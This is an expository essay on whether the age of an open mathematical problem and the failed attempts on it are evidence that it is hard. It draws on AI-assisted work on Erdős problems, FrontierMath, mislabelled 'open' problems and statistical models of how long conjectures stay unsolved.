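# Age and failed attempts as evidence that an open mathematical problem is hard

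## The argument from failed attempts to difficulty

An open problem is a question that nobody has settled. Many open problems are conjectures, which are precise statements that someone has proposed as true but could not prove. Mathematicians settle a conjecture by proving it, which means deriving it logically from accepted axioms and earlier theorems, or by disproving it, often with a single counterexample. Some conjectures stay open for a few months, while the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, dates from 1859 and stayed open until November 2026.

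When a problem has stayed open for decades despite attempts by capable people, mathematicians tend to infer that it is hard, and perhaps too hard for people altogether. This is the argument from failed attempts. Paul Erdős, the Hungarian mathematician whose questions supply much of the evidence about this argument, held a mild version of it. UCSD's *Erdös' Problems on Graphs* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that when a favourite problem stays unsolved, "it may indicate that new ideas will be needed".

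AI companies and commentators now make stronger versions of this argument. In August 2026, OpenAI presented an unreleased model's solutions to ten problems that, in the words Willison (2026) quotes, "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". The decade without progress is meant as evidence that the problems are hard. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) called frontier AI systems "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems". Twelve days earlier, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with internal models.

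### Measuring difficulty without a solver

For most purposes, nobody needs such an indirect measure of difficulty. Teachers and test designers have better ones, and AI researchers have borrowed them, most clearly in work on easy-to-hard generalization. These researchers train a model on problems that people can label reliably, then test whether it succeeds on harder ones. They worry that people may soon want AI systems to do tasks whose results people cannot check.

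Hase and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, define easy and hard by people's ability to label the data correctly. Their measures include the education level typically needed to answer the question, an expert's rating on an ordinal scale, and the number of reasoning steps. They found that models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard test questions as models trained on hard data. Other groups report that hard training data works better, and *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes the debate as ongoing, partly because many of the studies split their questions only coarsely into easy and hard.

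"Hard" in these studies is not very hard. One of the scales that Hase and colleagues use runs from third grade to eighth. That is a sensible place to start, but the scales cannot simply continue upward until they reach open problems:

- School grade has no value for a question that no graduate of any school can answer.
- The human success rate is zero for every open problem, so it cannot separate a mild one from a monstrous one.
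- Expert solving time becomes a lower bound. All anyone knows is that the problem takes longer than the time people have spent on it so far.

Measures based on models also require a known answer. Hase and colleagues use one that captures how hard it is for a model to generalize to a question, given some amount of training data, but someone has to know the right answer to score the model. Experts can rate a problem that nobody has solved, but they have little to go on except who tried it and where they got stuck, so their ratings rest largely on the same record of failed attempts. The argument from failed attempts is therefore roughly the measure of expert solving time, applied to a problem that no expert has solved.

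### An exam that ran out

AI testing also uses expert time to measure the difficulty of mathematical problems. The research institute Epoch AI publishes FrontierMath, a set of original problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI models. Every problem has a known answer that a program can check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* defines Tiers 1 to 3 as running from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem in the whole set takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take several days.

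Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of Epoch's FrontierMath Tier 4, each spending some weeks on a small piece of research and compressing the result into one checkable question. When the tier opened in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, and Epoch warned on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

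OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on the revised tier, in which Epoch had corrected twelve problems and removed seven in June. The figure fits 40 right answers on the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. The people who wrote the problems had solved them and knew how hard they were for a human, but the forecast that AI would need decades was still wrong. Difficulty for people was a poor guide to how long AI would need, even with the best possible information about that difficulty.

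An exam with an answer key also has a ceiling, because somebody had to solve each question before the model did. A perfect score shows that a model can match the people who wrote it on questions of that kind, but not how far it can surpass them. In May 2026 Greg Burnham of Epoch argued that new reasoning benchmarks would have to give up at least one of four conveniences, which Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists as "text only, short time horizon, easy to grade, and expert human superiority". Open problems give up expert human superiority. Epoch had already taken this approach in January with FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection it describes as having "resisted serious attempts by professional mathematicians". Those failed attempts are the evidence that the problems are hard, replacing the hours of expert work used as evidence in Tiers 1–4.

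Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, which describes a second Epoch benchmark of unsolved problems, gives another reason to test models on them. An open problem has no complete solution in the literature, so a model cannot reproduce one from its training data.

### Checking an answer nobody had

When a problem has no answer key, somebody has to read the proof to check it. Mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language mixed with symbols, skip steps they consider routine, and rely on expert referees to catch mistakes. Refereeing is slow, and referees cannot keep up with a machine that can produce hundreds of pages a day.

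Lean makes it possible to check a proof without a referee. It is a programming language in which an author can write both a mathematical statement and its proof, using definitions from a shared library called Mathlib. A core program, the kernel, then checks every inference and rejects any proof with a gap. In the setup that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, the model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair task. They mention in a footnote that the statement may also be independent of the axioms, in which case neither proof exists.

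People must still check that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians meant and translate the proof into Lean, where it can become far longer. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, with an 18-page argument. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because the argument relied on a deep earlier theorem that Mathlib lacked.

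A proof assistant's kernel can now check mechanically whether a solution is correct, but it cannot measure the solution's difficulty. It accepts a trivial proof and a historic one in the same way, so anyone who wants to tell them apart has to look at the history of the problem.

### Erdős and his problems

Much of that history concerns the problems of Erdős (1913–1996), who worked mainly in number theory and combinatorics. He travelled constantly and posed problems in person, in papers and in letters to mathematicians around the world. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* puts the total in the thousands. He attached cash prizes to many of them, from $10 or $25 up to thousands of dollars, depending on how important or difficult he thought the problem was. Such a prize is an expert's rating made near the start, before most of the attempts, unlike a reputation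 that a problem acquires by remaining unsolved.

Erdős's questions were scattered across more than a thousand papers until Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began to collect them in early 2023. He wanted the list for his own use and put it online, at erdosproblems.com, mostly so that he could reach it from anywhere. He also hoped, according to a blog post quoted in Quanta Magazine, that modern techniques might clear away the more obscure problems and leave a "core of interesting, difficult problems" that would "demonstrate the limits of our knowledge". This hope relies on the argument from failed attempts, which holds that if enough people try all the problems, the ones still unsolved are hard.

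The work of sorting the easy problems from the hard ones is far from finished. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* counts 1,221 problems in the database behind the Erdős Problems site as of 17 October 2026. Of these, 576 had been resolved, with 336 proofs, 139 disproofs and 101 answers of other kinds. The other 645 were labelled open or otherwise unresolved, though that label is sometimes wrong. At the start of September, the site had listed 652 unsolved problems.

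An entry on the site gives the problem's statement, its status and the known partial results, but not the number of people who tried and gave up. Visitors can mark that a problem looks difficult or tractable, or that they are working on it, but many never do. In December 2025, Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #143* showed "None" in every such field, although three mathematicians have published a partial solution. The amount of effort also varies enormously between problems. Epoch AI notes that many Erdős problems never drew much attention, while others became central to whole subfields.

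### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion in two parts.

1. The problem is well posed and unresolved.
2. It has been so for many years.
3. Many capable people seriously tried to solve it.
4. Had it been within human reach, one of them would probably have succeeded.
5. So it is probably out of human reach, and a system that solves it exceeds human ability.

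The argument should be judged on the problems that suit it best, not on an obscure entry from Bloom's list for which premise 3 is false. In the best cases, specialists have built careers on related questions, anyone who solved the problem would win a prize or be sure of fame, and partial results show both that people worked on it and where their methods stopped. Age adds evidence in these cases beyond the number of attempts, because each generation has tools that the previous one lacked. Mathematicians with a new tool like to try it on famous problems, so a question that is still open after sixty years has probably resisted several different kinds of approach.

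Adamczewski and Bloom defend something close to this. Bloom had criticised the use of his own list as a benchmark, partly because people had put far more effort into some of the problems than others. For the new benchmark he chose problems he considered interesting and difficult, most of which had received a great deal of attention in recent decades. Adamczewski and Bloom argue that a solution to one of them would "with high probability" contain important new ideas, but they add that some of the problems "may yet have surprisingly simple solutions".

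The argument depends mostly on premise 4, and a simple calculation shows what that premise assumes. Suppose that a problem is within reach, that each serious attempt has a probability p of solving it, and that the attempts are independent. Then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 10%, thirty attempts all fail only about 4% of the time, so thirty failures would be strong evidence that the problem is out of reach. Someone who initially gave the problem a 10% chance of being out of reach should raise that to about 72%.

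If p is 1% instead, thirty attempts all fail 74% of the time, and the same person should move from 10% to only about 13%. Roughly 300 independent failures would be as surprising as thirty were before. Real attempts are seldom independent, since people in one field read the same papers and use the same methods, so the effective number of attempts is smaller than the number made.

The failures therefore support a weak conclusion much better than a strong one. The weak conclusion is that the problem is harder than most problems mathematicians have solved, in the sense that a serious attempt has a lower chance of success. Thirty failures are good evidence for this because they count heavily against a p of 10% and barely at all against a p of 1%. The strong conclusion is that the problem is out of human reach, so that people would not solve it given some stated amount of time, effort and tools.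 A few dozen failures are too few to show this, because they can't distinguish a very small p from zero. A problem with a p of 1% looks hopeless to everyone who has tried it, but it would take only about a hundred attempts on average to solve.

The second half of step 5 needs the strong conclusion. If only the weak one holds, a system that solves the problem has done something impressive that most experts failed to do, but people might have solved it with more attempts. "Superhuman" can also mean faster and cheaper than people, whether or not people could have solved the problem. Willison reports OpenAI's statement that each of its ten August results cost less than $2,000 in computing, and notes that the company did not disclose how many other problems it spent that much on without a solution. A system that could cheaply make another attempt after many failures would already beat any human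 mathematician on speed and price, even if people could have solved all ten problems.

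## What the label "open" records, and how often it is wrong

The first of the argument's four premises, that the problem is well posed and unresolved, is less certain than it looks. In practice people take it from a list, and the keeper of a list can observe only that no proof has turned up so far, not that none exists. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, explain that "open" on Bloom's list of Erdős problems means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one.

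A problem can carry the label without being a hard unsolved question in at least four ways:

- Somebody has already published the answer, perhaps in passing or in the vocabulary of another field.
- The statement is ambiguous or has a trivial reading, so a correct solution to the words on the page can leave the intended question untouched.
- Nobody has searched the literature properly. The problem may well be open, but the label is no evidence of it.
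- Nobody can settle the question as posed. Some entries ask for an "estimate" of a quantity without fixing what would count as finished, and others may have no answer under the standard axioms.

The AI results of 2025 and early 2026 exposed many such cases, because each announcement prompted other people to look for what the announcers had missed.

### AlphaEvolve and the 56-year record

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs, test them and keep modifying the best ones. One result was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications, where the schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen had shown how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 matrix of blocks allows his method to be used twice, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.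 DeepMind's researchers wrote that for 56 years, beating 49 "over any field with characteristic 0 was an open problem". Fields of characteristic 0 are number systems, such as the fractions or the complex numbers, in which adding 1 to itself never leads back to 0.

Taken literally, that is false. According to *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a forum for users of the algebra software Maple, a method with 48 multiplications follows from a paper that Winograd published in 1968, a year before Strassen's. It depends on the identity

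a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂.

The last two products each involve only one of the matrices, so a program can compute them once per row or column and reuse them. For 4×4 matrices this takes 32 mixed products, 8 products for the rows and 8 for the columns, for a total of 48. Waksman reduced the total to 46 in 1970.

However, Winograd's identity requires b₂a₂ to equal a₂b₂, which is true of ordinary numbers but not generally of matrices. His method therefore can't be applied recursively to blocks of larger matrices, as Strassen's can. The question that remained open was about multiplication where order matters. That is a better question, but DeepMind's sentence omitted the condition. The company was more careful in its announcement, where, according to R&D World, it claimed the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm "in this setting".

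Even in this setting, related results appeared before the 56 years were over. Google DeepMind (2022) reported that an earlier system, AlphaTensor, beat Strassen's 49 multiplications in a finite field. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) gives AlphaTensor's count as 47, valid in characteristic 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Kaporin's *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations* (2024) reported a scheme with 48 multiplications, found by numerically solving the equations that any such scheme must satisfy. His own check confirmed the scheme only up to rounding error.

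Moran, Schwartz and Yuan nevertheless treat Kaporin's scheme as a valid algorithm over the complex numbers in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026). They prove that the standard symmetries of the problem cannot turn this scheme into one with real coefficients. Dumas and colleagues did turn AlphaEvolve's algorithm into one with rational coefficients, so the two algorithms are different. DeepMind's claim that AlphaEvolve was the first method to find a rank-48 algorithm for complex matrices therefore looks wrong, unless only algorithms with exact coefficients count.

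The 56 years also start from when a record was set, which is not quite the same as when the question was first asked. Once someone breaks a record, the open question becomes whether anyone can beat the new one. In *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, Epoch AI now asks solvers for 47 or fewer multiplications over the complex numbers. Someone could date that problem equally well to 1969 or to 2024.

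### Ten solutions that were already in print

In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Bloom's site when he came across Problem #339, which seemed too straightforward to still be open, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* He gave a screenshot of the page to GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, which found a published solution on the first query. The problem came from a 100-page paper by Erdős and Ronald Graham that had been cited roughly 700 times, and a person would have had to work out which of the citing papers dealt with this problem.

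Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then ran the same kind of search on every problem listed as open, telling the model to look for a solution despite the label. Bubeck and colleagues report that the search found published solutions to ten problems, noteworthy partial progress on ten others, and a misprint in the statement of another.

The answers had gone unnoticed for reasons that had little to do with difficulty. Problem #515, about integrals along a path in the complex plane, follows from a more general theorem in a 1984 paper that mentions neither Erdős nor his question. Christian Pommerenke solved #1043 in 1961, in a brief side comment between two theorems, and even the published review of his paper does not mention it. Most of the work for the solution was in an earlier paper he had written in German. As a graduate student, Sawhney had spent time on #490 before he found the solution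 in a paper titled "On a problem of P. Erdős".

Bloom and Terence Tao, the UCLA mathematician, responded by posting searches that came up empty. Bubeck and colleagues call such a posting a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution. It is better evidence than the label alone, but its strength depends on how well the model searches. The same report describes how two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After some false starts, it gave them an elegant proof of a lower bound. They soon learned that Noga Alon had posted the same proof nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 had not mentioned him, but a fresh query asking what was known about the question brought up his paper. One failed search by one model is therefore weak evidence, though it becomes stronger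 if differently worded searches also fail. Tao warns on his public wiki of AI contributions to the Erdős problems that "open" is a provisional status.

### A correct proof of the wrong version

Finding the literature doesn't help when the problem is misstated. In November 2025 Aristotle, a theorem-proving system made by the startup Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of Problem #124. The problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of several fixed bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, provided the bases are not too sparse.

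Erdős stated the problem in more than one way. In a 1996 paper, he and three co-authors excluded the smallest powers and required the bases to have no common factor. Elsewhere he restated the question without the condition on common factors, and the list's version also allowed the power 1. The AI system Aristotle proved this easier version. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google DeepMind, attributes the solution to a flaw in the problem's formulation and describes it as a trivial reduction to the literature.

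The proof passed Lean's check, and a person had to notice that the 1996 question was a different one.

### Christmas Day

Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price spent December 2025 giving GPT-5.2 batches of Erdős problems. They found that the model made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer. Barreto told Quanta Magazine that they learned to make the problem seem easier than it was. Telling the model that a problem was open therefore contributed to failed attempts, which the label is only supposed to report.

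Early on Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for #333, which asks whether the members of any sufficiently sparse set of whole numbers are all sums of two numbers from another, suitably thin set. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself before any human had. Within hours another user pointed to a 1977 paper by Erdős and Donald Newman.

Erdős posed the problem on Bloom's list in a 1980 publication, three years after publishing the theorem that answers it. Feng and colleagues, whose own system had already found the paper, call this "somewhat puzzling". Their account of the proof suggests that the connection is easy to miss because the 1977 theorem is about finite sets, and Erdős and Newman mention only in passing the step that extends it to infinite ones. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked the site's other users to search the literature harder.

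### Two results from January 2026

Ten days later, on 4 January, Barreto and Price had a solution to #728, a question about divisibility. They found the proof with GPT-5.2 Pro and used Aristotle to check it in Lean. This time nobody found an earlier solution. Tao called the result a milestone. He also said the literature might be empty because Erdős had misstated the problem, and users of Bloom's site had worked out what he probably meant only in the preceding few months.

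Problem #728 was therefore properly open, but the statement that GPT-5.2 Pro solved had been in circulation for only months. The earlier, faulty statement was at least 29 years old, since Erdős died in 1996. The problem's survival does not suggest great difficulty either. The survey *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) classes it as minor and within reach of known methods. Barreto, also a co-author of the DeepMind-led study, stresses there that the argument closely follows earlier human work, apparently Carl Pomerance's.

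In the other case, an AI-assisted solution to #281, a problem about sets of congruences, also looked new when it came out that month. Feng and colleagues include it in the main text of their paper among the results that later proved redundant with the literature, but a table a page later still lists it as a novel, fully autonomous solution. The discrepancy gives some idea of how fast these classifications were changing.

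### The study of 700 open problems

Announced successes are a poor sample for judging a list, because nobody announces the failures. From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then marked as open. On Tao's advice, they reported the failures too.

Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary language and has a component that checks them. That component passed 212 of the 700 responses as potentially correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, then narrowed the pool quickly, accepting that some of their judgments would be rough. This left 27 candidates for a smaller group of experts, who consulted outside specialists when a proof was right but its novelty was uncertain. The team could not grade 12 of the 212, for example because the question was open-ended.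 The remaining 200 came out as follows:

| Verdict | Responses | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a reading Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Most of the 50 misreadings in the middle row arose because nobody had given Aletheia the definitions used on Bloom's site, so it took a technical term in another legitimate sense. The row therefore doesn't show that 50 problems were badly stated. Some were, through faulty transcription or Erdős's own mistakes. Bloom's site had accurately copied #75, a question about infinite graphs, from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated it, although he had stated it correctly elsewhere. For a stronger version of #75, also misstated, the team could repair a model's proof only by assuming the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms of set theory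 neither prove nor refute. Such a proof settles the question for people who accept the extra axiom.

Of the 13 meaningful solutions, eight were already in the literature. Aletheia identified the published answer for five of these and worked out solutions to the other three, for which people later found older solutions. One of the three, #397, was essentially a question from the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team, and a commenter on a web forum had complained that it was too easy. Another, #1089, was answered in a remark in a 1981 paper by Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai, who seem not to have known that they were answering a question Erdős had asked.

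That left five results that looked new, with two problems solved completely and three partially. The team had counted nine before it finished searching the literature, which took longer than any other part of the work. Later accounts, in Quanta Magazine and in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, put the number at four. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty. They think it quite likely that people had also solved the remaining problems years ago but never thought the answers worth publishing, which nobody can check by searching the literature.

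The Aletheia team concludes that the problems it resolved had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty", and the case for this is strong. The solution to #652 follows immediately from a 1998 theorem about points and curves, and the part of #935 that Aletheia solved is at the level of a graduate student's exercise. The best of the five solutions, to #1051, concerns whether certain infinite sums are irrational, and the team later generalised it into a research paper. Even so, the team's experts judged that none of the five solutions would make a research paper on its own, and that the right specialist could easily have answered any of the questions.

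The conclusion does not extend to the rest of the list. A system that can solve only easy problems will return only easy ones, whether the other 687 are neglected or very hard. The unit distance problem was on the same list that December, and mathematicians had not overlooked it. The study does show that the list gave problems of very different difficulty the same label.

### Two error rates

The October search and the December study found published answers to 18 different problems out of about 700 marked open. That is a little under 3% of the list, and the true share could be higher because both searches could miss published answers. Scientific American reported in early 2026 that AI tools had helped to move about 100 Erdős problems into the solved column since October, mostly through literature search. "Mostly" implies more than 50, or at least 7% of a list that size. Outdated labels were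 a problem before AI tools too. Bloom's site changed 111 problems from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and some of those solutions were also years old.

The share of wrong labels on the whole list, however, is the wrong number for judging a newly announced solution, because wrong labels are more common among solved problems. In the DeepMind-led study, eight of the 700 labels, or about 1%, turned out to be wrong because of existing literature. Those eight make up 62% of the 13 problems that Aletheia solved as intended. A problem that somebody has already solved is within human ability, and a model may have seen the solution during training, so such problems are far more likely than average to be among the first a system solves.

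The second rate should fall over time, because each search removes some of the problems wrongly listed as open, and stronger systems solve more of those that really are open. The label "open" on Bloom's list is better evidence in December 2026 than it was in September 2025, when nobody had run these searches across the whole list. It has not become better evidence on lists that haven't been searched or worked on in this way.

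### Dating a problem

A problem's age runs from its first statement to its resolution, and either date can be far off. The table lists seven problems that the two searches found had already been solved. Its dates are those of the publications that Bubeck et al. and Feng et al. cite, so Erdős may have asked some of the questions earlier in conversation.

| Problem | Posed | Answered | Years actually open | Apparent age in 2025 |
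|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1043 | 1958 | 1961 | 3 | 67 |
| #515 | 1961 | 1984 | 23 | 64 |
| #992 | 1964 | 1994 | 30 | 61 |
| #1089 | 1975 | 1981 | 6 | 50 |
| #333 | 1980 | 1977 | 0 | 45 |
| #397 | 1980 | 2012 | 32 | 45 |
| #705 | 1981 | 1999 | 18 | 44 |

The median apparent age of these seven problems is 50 years, but they were actually open for a median of 18. Problems #333 and #707 were never open. Marshall Hall had disproved #707 with an offhand example in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it.

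An overlooked answer can only make a problem seem to have been open longer than it was. The recorded starting date usually overstates the age too, because lists tend to date a problem from its first appearance in any form, and the version eventually solved may be much newer, as with #728. Age used as evidence should therefore be measured from when the exact version that was solved was first posed to when it was first proved, even if that proof went unnoticed. For a problem that is still unsolved, an accurate entry would be "no solution found as of the last search", with the date of that search.

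These errors are also more likely for obscure problems than for famous ones. A side comment that answers #1043 was published in 1961 and went unnoticed, whereas thousands of people would have recognised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An obscure problem's recorded age is therefore less reliable, and even an accurate age is weak evidence that such a problem is hard.

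## How long conjectures stay open, and what age alone shows

Several estimates of how long conjectures usually stay open suggest that a hundred years is quite ordinary. Yet under Premise 2 of the argument from failed attempts, a conjecture that has been open that long, assuming its listed date is right, shows a sign of difficulty. Whether an old conjecture is less likely than a new one to be solved soon is a separate question, and the data provide little evidence on it.

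### Eighteen conjectures, then 144

In December 2010, New Scientist published a forecast by Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland about P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. They took 18 solved mathematical problems, calculated the share that had been solved by each age, and gave P versus NP roughly a 50% chance of being solved by 2024.

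One reader objected that the sample contained only solved problems, so it left out the ones that were staying open longest. Another wrote in a letter published in the magazine that there are far more mathematicians now than in earlier centuries, with better tools, so old waiting times may be a poor guide to new ones.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, tried again with more data. From about 160 conjectures on Wikipedia, they kept the 144 whose dates they could establish. Mathematicians had resolved 60 of these by January 2012, and 84 were still open. For the open ones, Hisano and Sornette used the age so far.

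Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures on their list grew by about 2% a year. World population, which they used as a rough stand-in for the number of mathematicians, grew at a similar pace. This growth makes very long waits rare on the list, even if mathematicians solve very few conjectures. A conjecture can have lasted 200 years only if somebody posed it at least 200 years ago, and at 2% growth people then posed about one conjecture for every 55 they pose now. They write that the growth "essentially hides the true distribution" of waiting times.

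To get around this, they simulated lists of conjectures that grew at 2% a year, drawing each conjecture's waiting time from a chosen distribution. They then looked for the settings that best reproduced the real list, leaving out waits and ages under 20 years because the real list seemed to be missing many of those. In the simplest version, every open conjecture has the same chance of being resolved each year. The best fit was 1% a year, which makes the average wait 100 years.

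A short calculation gives almost the same number. If the number of open conjectures grows by a proportion g each year, and people solve a proportion λ of them each year, the ratio of solved to open conjectures settles at λ/g. After the 20-year cut, the real list had 42 solved conjectures and 80 open ones. With g = 0.02, that makes λ about 0.0105.

In the same model, conjectures already solved waited 1/(λ + g) on average, or 33 years with λ at 0.01, while a new conjecture will wait 100 years on average. The difference arises because slow conjectures posed recently haven't had time to be solved. A forecaster who looked only at solved conjectures, as Arbesman and Courtland did, would therefore estimate the average wait at about a third of its true length.

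This evidence doesn't establish that the rate is constant. Hisano and Sornette tried three other families of distributions, and the differences in fit were not significant. About half a dozen solved conjectures also lay far from their best curve. They preferred the constant rate because it was the simplest, and wrote that the data were too few and too unstable "to allow for a meaningful conclusion". The Mathematical Intelligencer published the work in 2013 under the title *Challenges to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures*.

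### A half-life of 117 years

The research group AI Impacts collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) reports the result as a survival curve, which shows the share of conjectures still open at each age.

The method, called the Kaplan–Meier estimator, comes from medical statistics, where some patients are still alive when a study ends. At each age, it counts only the conjectures that reached that age unsolved. If 50 conjectures reached age 30 and mathematicians resolved one of them that year, the curve drops by 2% of its height. A conjecture that is 40 years old and still open counts for its first 40 years and then leaves the calculation. Including open problems in this way fixes the worst fault in the New Scientist forecast.

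AI Impacts found that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted closely. An exponential curve means a constant rate, so the two estimates convert into the same units:

| Estimate | Resolution rate | Half-life | Mean wait | Still open after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hisano and Sornette | 1.0% a year | 69 years | 100 years | 37% |
| Bergal | 0.59% a year | 117 years | 169 years | 55% |

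The figure of 100 is a mean and 117 is a half-life, so they can't be compared directly. The two results agree on the order of magnitude, but Bergal's rate is about 40% lower, a larger gap than the figures suggest. Both samples come from Wikipedia, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent samples would give.

Bergal lists several biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make conjectures seem to be solved faster than they are. Especially hard conjectures may be more notable, which would have the opposite effect. Very recent solutions are probably easier to remember. The last hundred years of the curve rest on few data points. AI Impacts fitted the exponential without the final point, at 750 years, because the curve reaches zero there and the spreadsheet's fitting function does not accept a zero.

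How conjectures get onto such lists matters a good deal, but the table is still informative about the ones listed. Between a third and a half of them, or slightly more, stay open for at least a century, so reaching that age is unremarkable.

### What a constant rate implies

If the resolution rate is a constant λ, the share of conjectures still open at age t is e^(−λt). The chance that a conjecture already open for t years lasts another s years is the share open at t + s divided by the share open at t:

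e^(−λ(t + s)) / e^(−λt) = e^(−λs).

The age t cancels, so under this model a conjecture's age is no evidence of how hard the remaining work is. If the chance of resolution is 1% a year, a conjecture posed this morning has an 18% chance of being resolved within 20 years, and so does one from the seventeenth century. Similarly, a radioactive atom that has existed for a million years is as likely to decay tomorrow as one that formed today.

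Under a constant rate, the years a problem has already stayed open don't change its chance of being solved in the years ahead. This is easy to forget, even for people who have just fitted the model. Hisano and Sornette lowered their forecast of the chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024 from 50% to 41%. They describe the figure as combining the 1% annual rate with the growth in the number of mathematicians. But a constant 1% rate alone gives the same 41% chance of a solution within 53 years, counting from 1971, when Stephen Cook stated the problem precisely. By 2012 the problem had already been open for 41 of those years, and the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 was about 11%. Letting the rate grow by 2% a year from 2012 raises this only to 13%. The problem was still open at the end of 2024, which hardly helps to distinguish between the forecasts.

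A constant rate can also fit tolerably well and still be wrong. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes such a case from February 2026. He had modelled how AI agents fail during long tasks by assuming a constant chance of failure per unit of task length. Gus Hamilton then fitted the Weibull distribution, which has an extra parameter k. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls over time if k is smaller. Hamilton found values near 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people, so Ord gave up the constant rate. These values describe failures at tasks, so they do not carry over to solutions of conjectures. But it took a lot of data to tell a falling rate from a constant one, and a list of 144 conjectures does not provide a lot, especially as it probably omits many that were solved within a few decades.

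### When problems differ

The resolution rate should fall with age because easier problems tend to be solved first. Imagine 100 new problems, half with a 5% chance of resolution each year and half with a 0.5% chance. After 50 years, about four of the easier problems and 39 of the harder ones would still be open. The average yearly chance of resolution among the open problems would have dropped from 2.75% to about 0.9%, even though no single problem had become harder.

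Real problems will not fall into two groups, so it helps to let the rate λ vary continuously. Suppose that across new problems it follows a Gamma distribution, a flexible family for positive quantities, with shape a and rate parameter b. Here b is a number of years. The density of problems with resolution rate λ is then proportional to

λ^(a − 1) e^(−bλ), with an average rate of a/b.

A problem with resolution rate λ is still open at age t with probability e^(−λt). Multiplying the two expressions gives the density among the problems that survive to age t:

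λ^(a − 1) e^(−(b + t)λ).

This is another Gamma distribution with the same shape, but with b + t in place of b, so each unsuccessful year adds one to b. The average resolution rate at age t is therefore a/(b + t). Comparing the total area under the two densities gives the share of problems still open, which is (b/(b + t))^a.

Take a = 1 and b = 50 as an example. These values are illustrative and do not come from a fit.

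| Age of the problem | Average resolution rate | Chance of resolution within 20 years | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 2% a year | 29% | 50 years |
| 50 years | 1% a year | 17% | 100 years |
| 100 years | 0.67% a year | 12% | 150 years |
| 200 years | 0.4% a year | 7% | 250 years |
| Any age, at a constant rate of 0.01 | 1% a year | 18% | 69 years |

In this example, a century without a solution cuts the chance of one in the next 20 years by more than half. Age is informative only to the extent that the problems differed to begin with, which the shape a controls. With a = 100 and b = 5,000, new problems still have an average rate of 2%, but nearly all have rates close to it. After a hundred years, the average rate for those still open has fallen only to 1.96%.

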